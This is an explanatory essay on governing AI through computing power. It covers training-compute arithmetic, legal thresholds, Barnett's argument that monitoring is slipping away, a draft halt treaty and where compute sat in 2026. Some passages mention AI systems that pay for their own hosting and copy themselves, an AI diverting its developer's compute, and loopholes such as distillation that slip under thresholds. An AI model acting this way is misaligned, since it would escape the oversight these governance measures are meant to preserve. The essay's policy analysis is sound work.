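# Cheaper AI, Self-Hosted Systems and the Detection of Unauthorised Computing

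## What AI systems cost to train and run, and why governments watch computing power

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. AI also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those over the internet. Compute requires physical chips, which sit in buildings, draw electricity and come from a few companies. Governments therefore watch compute to learn who is building the most powerful AI. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

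However, the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. A small state or a private group may later be able to afford what once took a large company's data centre, and some researchers expect "self-sovereign agents", AI systems that pay for their own machines. Capable AI could then run on hardware that no authority watches. How likely that is, and whether anyone would notice, depends first on how AI uses chips.

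### Training, inference and the arithmetic of a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time to improve the model's output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Once training is over, the developer can run many copies of the model.

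Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. The unit is the FLOP ("floating-point operation"), a single operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

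The usual reference chip today is the H100, the A100's successor. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for it in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure relies on skipping zeros in the model's parameters. Without skipping them, the chip performs half as many, about 989 trillion.

That is enough to turn a training budget into chips and months. Take 10^26 FLOP, the line in California's law. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of top speed (a round figure, and a better or worse engineering team would move it). Then:

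- one H100 performs 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 4 × 10^14, FLOP per second;
- a 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month;
- 10^26 divided by 10^21 is 100,000, so the run takes about 100,000 chip-months.

A developer could use those chip-months by running 100,000 H100s for one month, 33,000 for three months or a little over 8,000 for a year. One who wanted to stay small and unnoticed would favour the last option, but the model would be well behind the leaders by the time it was finished. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

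The three-month version would be hard to overlook. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 33,000 of them draw about 23 megawatts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments. The total would therefore be about 46 megawatts, as much as about 36,000 American homes use.

Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ. Inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so Epoch AI published a separate index for it in November 2026.

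The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world total. The 33,000 chips in the example are about 0.2 per cent of that total, so a cluster can occupy a conspicuous building and still hold a tiny share of the chips in circulation.

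### Why the same ability gets cheaper

The standard illustration of falling training costs comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test how well programs identify what a picture shows. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

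They trace such falls to improvements in hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, doubled about every two years for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. Algorithmic efficiency concerns how much computation a task needs. Better methods halved the compute required to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In their notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h stands for the hardware, and that budget yields a performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a stands for the algorithms. Performance as a function of money is therefore f_a(f_h(*i*)), and the two kinds of progress multiply.

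At these rates, price-performance doubles twice in four years, a factor of 4, and the compute requirement halves a little over five times, a factor of about 40. Together they reduce the cost by a factor of about 160, which would bring $1,000 down to roughly $6. This is close to the reported $5, which suggests that the two trends explain most of the fall and that better methods contributed far more than better chips. However, these are historical rates for one narrow task, and today's language models have their own rates.

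The two sources also affect compute monitoring differently. Better chips make a run cheaper and reduce the number of chips it needs, but leave its FLOP unchanged. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP, so a model of a given ability can fall below a threshold that its predecessor crossed. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers benefit from the same improvements as newcomers, and get a better model for the old budget.

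### Why chips can be watched, and why training is easier to see

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. Large projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, which makes them detectable. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, but nobody can take back a file once it has spread. Computing power is also easy to measure and report. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design and the manufacture of the machines that print the finest circuits.

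Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's database. Google designs only the general layout of its chips, while its partner Broadcom does the detailed design and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An authority that wanted to know where new chips go would have few companies to ask. Cloud providers also keep their own records on many of the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

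Outsiders without legal powers can count chips only roughly. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales from company revenues, estimated prices and analysts' reports. This works fairly well for Nvidia, which has disclosed some totals. For Huawei's production in 2025, the paper cites estimates of around 700,000 and 800,000 chips from two analyst firms and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Uncertainty of that size is acceptable when comparing the computing power of whole countries, but it is many times larger than a 33,000-chip cluster, which could therefore go unnoticed. An authority that could demand sales records should be able to count much more accurately, but only if the records are honest and the chips stay where they were sold.

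Monitoring computing power works best for training. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together in large data centres. Once a model is trained, each copy needs enough memory to hold the parameters and enough speed to answer its users, but separate copies can be far apart.

The models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), show how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. R&D World reported that xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in about 122 days and then doubled it. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI article, xAI used 200,000 H100s for Grok 3 and spent at least ten times as much compute on the main phase of its training as on that of Grok 2. If Grok 3 kept the whole cluster busy, Grok 2 took at most the equivalent of 20,000 H100s running for the same length of time. xAI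 later released the parameters of Grok 2.5, a model of that older generation. Running it takes eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to release notes quoted by a user in the forum thread *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and NVIDIA lists servers with eight of them as a standard product. Training that uses on the order of 20,000 chips therefore produces a model that can run on one such server, whose chips draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load, about as much as two electric kettles.

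Inference for the mass market is as easy to detect as training. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of the company's compute in 2025, which means hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in very large data centres. Inference is hard to detect when one group runs a single copy, or a few dozen copies, for its own purposes.

### Two meanings of "sovereign" and three kinds of unauthorised use

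The term "sovereign" AI is used in two very different senses. It usually means a system that a state or an organisation hosts for itself. A ministry, for example, might download an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) and run it on its own servers, so that no foreign company can read its queries or cut it off. This is generally lawful, and an organisation with an address and a budget is responsible for the system. The term can also mean a system that hosts itself, paying for the computers it runs on and moving between them without continuing human help. The developer is not involved in running either kind, but an inspector can visit the ministry and may find nobody to visit if the system hosts itself.

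"Unauthorised" computing needs dividing up as well, because what a monitor has to find out differs from case to case.

- Undeclared chips are chips that the authority does not know about, in an unregistered data centre or behind a false customs form. The task is to find them.
- Forbidden work on declared chips happens at a site the authority knows. An operator might register a cluster for weather forecasting and train a language model on it. Here the inspectors know where to look and have to establish what the chips are doing, perhaps from outside signals such as power draw. Researchers call this workload classification.
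- Stolen or diverted compute belongs to an owner who has not agreed to its use. The culprit may be an intruder with somebody's cloud password, an employee, or conceivably an AI system with access to its developer's machines. The owner pays the electricity bill and has every reason to look into it, whereas an owner who is breaking the rules has every reason to help conceal the work.

A method that works well for one of these can be useless for another. Satellite pictures may reveal a new building, but they will not show that an engineer is running a private job overnight in an existing one.

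### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter because training compute correlates, though imperfectly, with a model's ability. Developers can also calculate it before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it. They do not think a threshold should determine what precautions a developer must take, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may be dangerous.

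Two such thresholds are in force in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to define which models are general-purpose.

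California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later changes as well as the original training run, according to the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million form a separate category of "large" developers under the law.

The United States had a federal rule at the same level for about fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the parameters from theft and share the results of safety tests. It also covered large computing clusters, whatever they were used for. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

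The table below repeats the earlier calculation, with the same 40 per cent assumption, for these lines and for Grok 4, whose training run was the largest known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026.

| Training compute | What it marks | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: general-purpose model, if it generates language | about 33 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumed systemic risk | about 3,300 |
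| 10^26 FLOP | California: frontier model | about 33,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 | about 160,000 |

The EU's threshold now looks low compared with the largest models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and member governments had asked it to. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions.

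It is unclear whether compute thresholds should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler write that better algorithms are a reason to lower them, because the same ability takes less compute. But falling costs also bring more and smaller developers above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the models just above it turn out to be fairly harmless. The thresholds count only the compute used to make a model, so someone who downloads a finished one and runs it unchanged on eight chips adds nothing to the count.

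## The view that monitoring will stop working as AI gets cheaper

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He thinks they can now but are losing the ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that argues for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. His question also matters for less drastic policies, because a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI would have to monitor the same chips.

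The core of the argument has five steps:

1. A rule covers every training run above some amount of compute, and inspectors watch the clusters large enough to carry one out.
2. Better algorithms lower the compute that a dangerous model needs.
3. The threshold has to come down as well, or dangerous models will slip under it.
4. Fewer chips are enough to reach a lower threshold, so inspectors have to watch smaller clusters, of which there are many more.
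5. Eventually the clusters are too small and too numerous to watch. Barnett's example of the end point is a dangerous model that somebody could train on a single consumer graphics chip.

He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to build a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

How soon the fifth step arrives depends on the speed of the second. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that now needs 33,000 H100s for three months will need 11,000 after one year, about 1,200 after three and 15 after seven. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the model will need only 9 after two years.

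Sastry and colleagues, who see compute as a good way to govern AI, gave a similar warning in 2024. They wrote that monitoring works best when an ability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Progress in algorithms and chips weakens the first two conditions. Training methods that need less communication between chips could weaken the third by letting a developer spread one run over several smaller sites. They concluded that AI was becoming "somewhat less governable" each year. This is milder than Barnett's conclusion, partly because they expected the most capable models to keep needing very large clusters.

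### The treaty that Barnett wants to keep possible

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty on which Barnett bases his analysis. Barnett is one of the paper's four main authors, all from MIRI, so the two papers present one position, not two independent findings. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

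| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and a declared site open to monitoring |

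Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites. People could keep running existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They set it low because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model. They count between 50 and 100 models above the limit as of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals, lists other draft treaties with outright bans at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over six years.

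The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a cluster just under the limit could therefore do a small run in secret, but a forbidden one would take years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues hesitated to set a lower limit because smaller clusters are harder to find, though they mention 8 as a possible later limit.

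All of this assumes that algorithms do not improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same 16 chips could do in nine days what used to take them two years. The treaty therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training over many sites. Scher and colleagues point out that progress can also come in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own.

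Barnett agrees that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research. These limits would be hard to enforce, but the number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, though this would achieve much less if AI systems were doing the research.

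### Why a trained model is harder to contain

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint. They concern hardware, the erosion of thresholds, the existence of dangerous models, and politics. He rates five as "almost impossible" to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress;
- new methods of building AI, including longer inference;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
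- the release of such a model;
- the release of an AI system that can keep itself running without people.

The ratings are his own judgements. All five concern methods or software, which anyone can copy. His table rates failures of hardware tracking as only "difficult" to reverse, although he also writes that very wide proliferation of chips might be irreversible in practice. Political obstacles, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors, can change.

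Barnett considers training the best time to intervene, because a finished model runs on a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it and is easy to copy. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government that wants to contain it has to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Deleting the model would not be enough, because its owner could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Ordinary training puts copies of the parameters on many chips and saves intermediate versions. The developer might also deliberately keep a copy, which would be much easier than stealing one from outside. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so he would respond to a dangerous model, even an unreleased one, by monitoring the developer's inference and watching for leaks of the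 parameters. He concedes that the parameters might already have leaked.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, reports that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to it. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that leaves inference on existing models largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If that judgement no longer holds, the treaty would need a much more intrusive inspection system.

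An AI system that could rent computers and copy itself to new ones would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme options, including shutting down the internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even the pulses might fail, since some data centres are shielded against them.

### Thresholds that miss the risk

Barnett assumes that compute thresholds work at first and argues that they become less effective over time. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that thresholds ever tracked risk well. They treat two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Hooker adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

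One of Hooker's examples is distillation, in which a developer uses the output of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". The student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below it. The Scher treaty would block this for new models by banning the teacher's training run, but existing models could still serve as teachers.

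Another example is longer inference, in which a developer has a finished model reason through more steps, or produce many answers and pick the best one. This takes extra compute each time the model runs but adds nothing to the training total. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques yield gains of 5 to 20 times over the base model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* also treats OpenAI's o1, an early model built to reason at length, as a challenge to compute thresholds. Barnett is less worried about longer inference than about better algorithms, because dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters that inspectors are already watching.

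Hooker also shows small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. However, developers can use more compute to train a small model by giving it far more data, so these comparisons may overstate how much the link between ability and training compute has weakened.

Barnett's problem calls for a threshold that falls over time, and not all of the proposed changes would provide one. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. That percentile would tend to rise as long as the leading training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. This would lower the threshold automatically, but inspectors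 would still have to find the smaller clusters.

### Whether the same ability stays dangerous

How dangerous a model is depends on the defences it meets as well as its ability, but the five steps treat danger as a fixed level of ability. A model that can break into a power grid's control system today may be much less of a threat in five years if the operators have fixed the flaws it relies on. For the threshold to stay where it is while algorithms improve threefold a year, defences would have to improve so fast that the model an attacker needs would, with today's methods, cost three times as much to build each year. If defences improve more slowly, the threshold still has to fall, but more slowly than Barnett's argument suggests.

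Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that costs collapse but draws a different conclusion. She thinks that trying to keep a fixed ability from terrorists indefinitely would be both invasive and ineffective. She imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking every year, until inspectors would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, nuclear controls have also been enormously costly, but were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

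Toner would use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its general spread. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help the operators of critical infrastructure to secure their systems. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argue for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), on the grounds that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer hardware alone, accept that some risky abilities will become available on it, and use the more powerful models to prepare defences in the meantime.

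Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. The evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance between attack and defence as hard to predict and cites one study that finds attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Toner herself does not expect adaptation to be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years.

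She also excludes the risk that people lose control of AI systems, which is Barnett's main worry. Better vaccines and safer software do not stop a model from helping to build a more capable successor. The objection that defences will improve is therefore strong against permanent monitoring aimed at terrorists, but fairly weak against permanent monitoring aimed at AI that automates AI research.

Barnett also acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it. He infers that governments should act early. This is reasonable for cheap measures that keep options open, but it is a poor guide to how much governments should pay, since the same uncertainty would justify acting at almost any date. The uncertainty also makes it hard to test his claim that the window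 is closing, because the trends he cites are real but do not show how much time is left.

### What Barnett would do now, and what it would cost

Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments should find out where existing chips are and do more against smuggling. They should keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later. They should fund tools that can tell training from inference and withstand tampering by a state, and require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware. The United States and China should start exchanging information about their data centres and their models' abilities.

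Barnett describes the costs as "relatively small" but gives no figures. This is plausible for the talks and the reporting rules, but the hardware measures would burden some people much more. He suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them to cloud services. This would barely affect a start-up that already rents its chips, but a hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own AI server might no longer be able to buy one. New chips would also need an always-on mechanism that proves their location, and would stop working without it. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit any mechanism for disabling chips remotely, and that central control over compute invites abuse of power.

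The treaty itself would be far more expensive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. Barnett adds that if states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch their AI chips off altogether and lose the economic value of running existing models.

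Some of the hardware also has yet to be developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that measure their own computation, and another 4 years for them to spread widely enough. With threefold annual progress, the 33,000-chip run would need only about 80 chips after five and a half years, or about 5 after eight. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about the second stage. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

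## The view that the most capable AI will stay visible

Barnett asks how cheap one dangerous ability will become. Pilz and colleagues also ask what the largest developers will do with the improvements that lower its cost. They expect those developers to build more capable systems, which requires data centres too big to overlook. On this view, governments may lose track of old abilities but can still monitor the places where new ones appear.

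### Two effects of the same improvement

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" for the relation between the money a developer spends on training compute and the performance of the resulting model. They write it as *p* = f_c(*i*), where *i* is the investment, *p* is the performance and f_c combines the hardware and algorithm functions from the ImageNet example. As chips and methods improve, the same *i* yields a higher *p*. On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, the curve shifts, and the shift has two effects:

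- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys a higher level of performance.

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $100 million, and training then becomes ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now build what the larger one built before. The larger one can build a model that would have cost $10 billion at the old efficiency, so it is still ten times ahead. Suppose also that a dangerous ability, X, would have cost $5 billion at the old efficiency. The table shows what each budget is worth at the old efficiency.

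| | $1 billion budget | $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $100 million |
| After one tenfold gain | $10 billion, enough for X | $1 billion |
| After two tenfold gains | $100 billion, enough for X | $10 billion, enough for X |

The smaller developer gets X after the larger one, once there has been another tenfold gain. Gains of this size have happened. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price.

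The delay in years is log(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency). Epoch AI estimates, with great uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If hardware price-performance also doubles every two years, overall efficiency improves by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The $100 million developer is then about 19 months behind, and somebody with $1 million is almost five years behind. If the compute requirement instead fell sixtyfold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, the 19 months would shrink to about six.

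The formula depends on a conceptual model, whose curves Pilz and colleagues drew to illustrate their argument and did not fit to data. They also distinguish performance, a measurable score such as the error in predicting the next word, from capabilities, the problems an AI model can solve in the world. Performance rises steadily, but a capability can appear abruptly, so nobody can use the curve to predict when X will arrive.

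### Why large developers should meet new dangers first

If performance follows investment, the biggest spenders are the first to reach each new level of capability, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed previously unknown abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding. They conclude that governments should concentrate on the few leading developers, who should test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results so that others can prepare before the abilities spread. Cloud companies could check who their large customers are and develop ways to shut down a model that is causing harm.

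However, some capable systems take little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took around the same time. Tools like it could help somebody design a biological weapon, and an inspector who watched only the largest training runs would miss them.

A developer can also fail to notice what its own model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities will be discovered only after the model is widely available. Even inspectors who know about a data centre therefore depend on someone testing the models inside it to find these abilities.

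### What widens the lead and what removes it

The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. All three assumptions are false, and Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens without them.

Dropping the first two mostly helps the leaders. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. By the formula above, a leader that multiplies its budget by twenty adds about two years to the delay for a follower whose budget stays the same. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4, so rivals have to wait for leaks, hire its staff or find the same methods themselves.

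A performance ceiling, however, narrows the leader's advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, and a company that spends a thousand times as much on the task today gains almost nothing. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, every further gain in efficiency brings the others closer.

Diminishing returns can also narrow the gap, even without a ceiling. Suppose the leader makes errors on 15 per cent of tasks and the follower on 20 per cent, and each tenfold gain removes a quarter of a model's remaining errors. After two such gains, their error rates are about 8.4 and 11.3 per cent. The follower is still one tenfold gain behind, but the gap has narrowed from 5 percentage points to less than 3. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the use. In financial trading, for example, a tiny advantage can win most of the profit.

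Training data could also run short. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that developers might exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026. If that happened, a company with a large private stock of data could overtake one with more chips. The largest data centres are still expanding in late 2026, so any shortage has not stopped the growth in compute.

The third assumption matters most for monitoring. In the shorter version of the paper, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Pilz and colleagues name access to other people's models as one of two key limitations. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the ability spreads immediately and permanently. A thief who copies the parameters from the developer's servers gains the same ability without any public release. Either way, the delay drops to zero, because the new user pays nothing for training and needs only enough hardware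 to run the model, which for Grok 2.5 was eight chips.

### Why cheaper training has not meant less spending

Developers might also respond to better methods by spending less on compute. Many commentators predicted this in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. If they were right, the leading developers' data centres would shrink and become harder to pick out. Epoch AI argued at the time that spending on compute would rise.

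One is the performance effect, in which a better method makes a very large run a better investment by raising the expected result at every scale. Empirical "scaling laws" describe how a model improves as its developer adds compute. The effect holds only for methods that still work at large scale, and Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations to do so. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps people to copy an existing level of ability cheaply, and gives the leaders little reason to build bigger clusters.

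The other effect is substitution, which depends on how easily AI can replace other things that businesses pay for, above all human work. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), businesses shift spending to AI as its price falls, and its share of the economy grows. If it replaces them poorly, businesses buy roughly as much AI as they already wanted and keep the savings.

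Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, had based the same prediction on the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption. Epoch AI considers this argument weak because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption, and AI may not behave like energy.

Its own evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. Spending has continued to rise since. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. These figures refute the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but they do not show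 that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have put money into AI anyway.

The increase is also not certain to last. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as few people want a second mobile phone. It expects AI to avoid saturation because AI could eventually do most human work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, roughly a hundred times what the country was spending on computing hardware. But if AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, Epoch AI would expect better methods to reduce total spending.

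### Where the computing power is in 2026

More spending keeps the leaders visible only if the money goes to a few places, as it has so far. The table lists the five largest known AI data centres in late November 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built.

| Data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
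| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 megawatts |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 megawatts |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 megawatts |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 megawatts |

Colossus 2 alone is about 45 times the size of the 33,000-chip cluster that could reach California's threshold in three months. The five sites together hold almost 4.9 million H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025.

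The computing capacity of the largest single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and mid-2026, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is rough, and the yearly factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when Epoch varied the data within plausible errors. Epoch expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then two with around 3.5 million H100-equivalents each. The owner of a site this large can divide it among many jobs instead of using it as one training cluster. A developer can also link several sites for a single run, though this is still uncommon.

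Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share alone at around 25 per cent of all AI compute sold since 2022.

A state that wanted to build a leading model in secret would have trouble getting the chips it needed from non-American suppliers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. About 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's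 *Huawei Horinger*, roughly one-eighteenth as many as Colossus 2.

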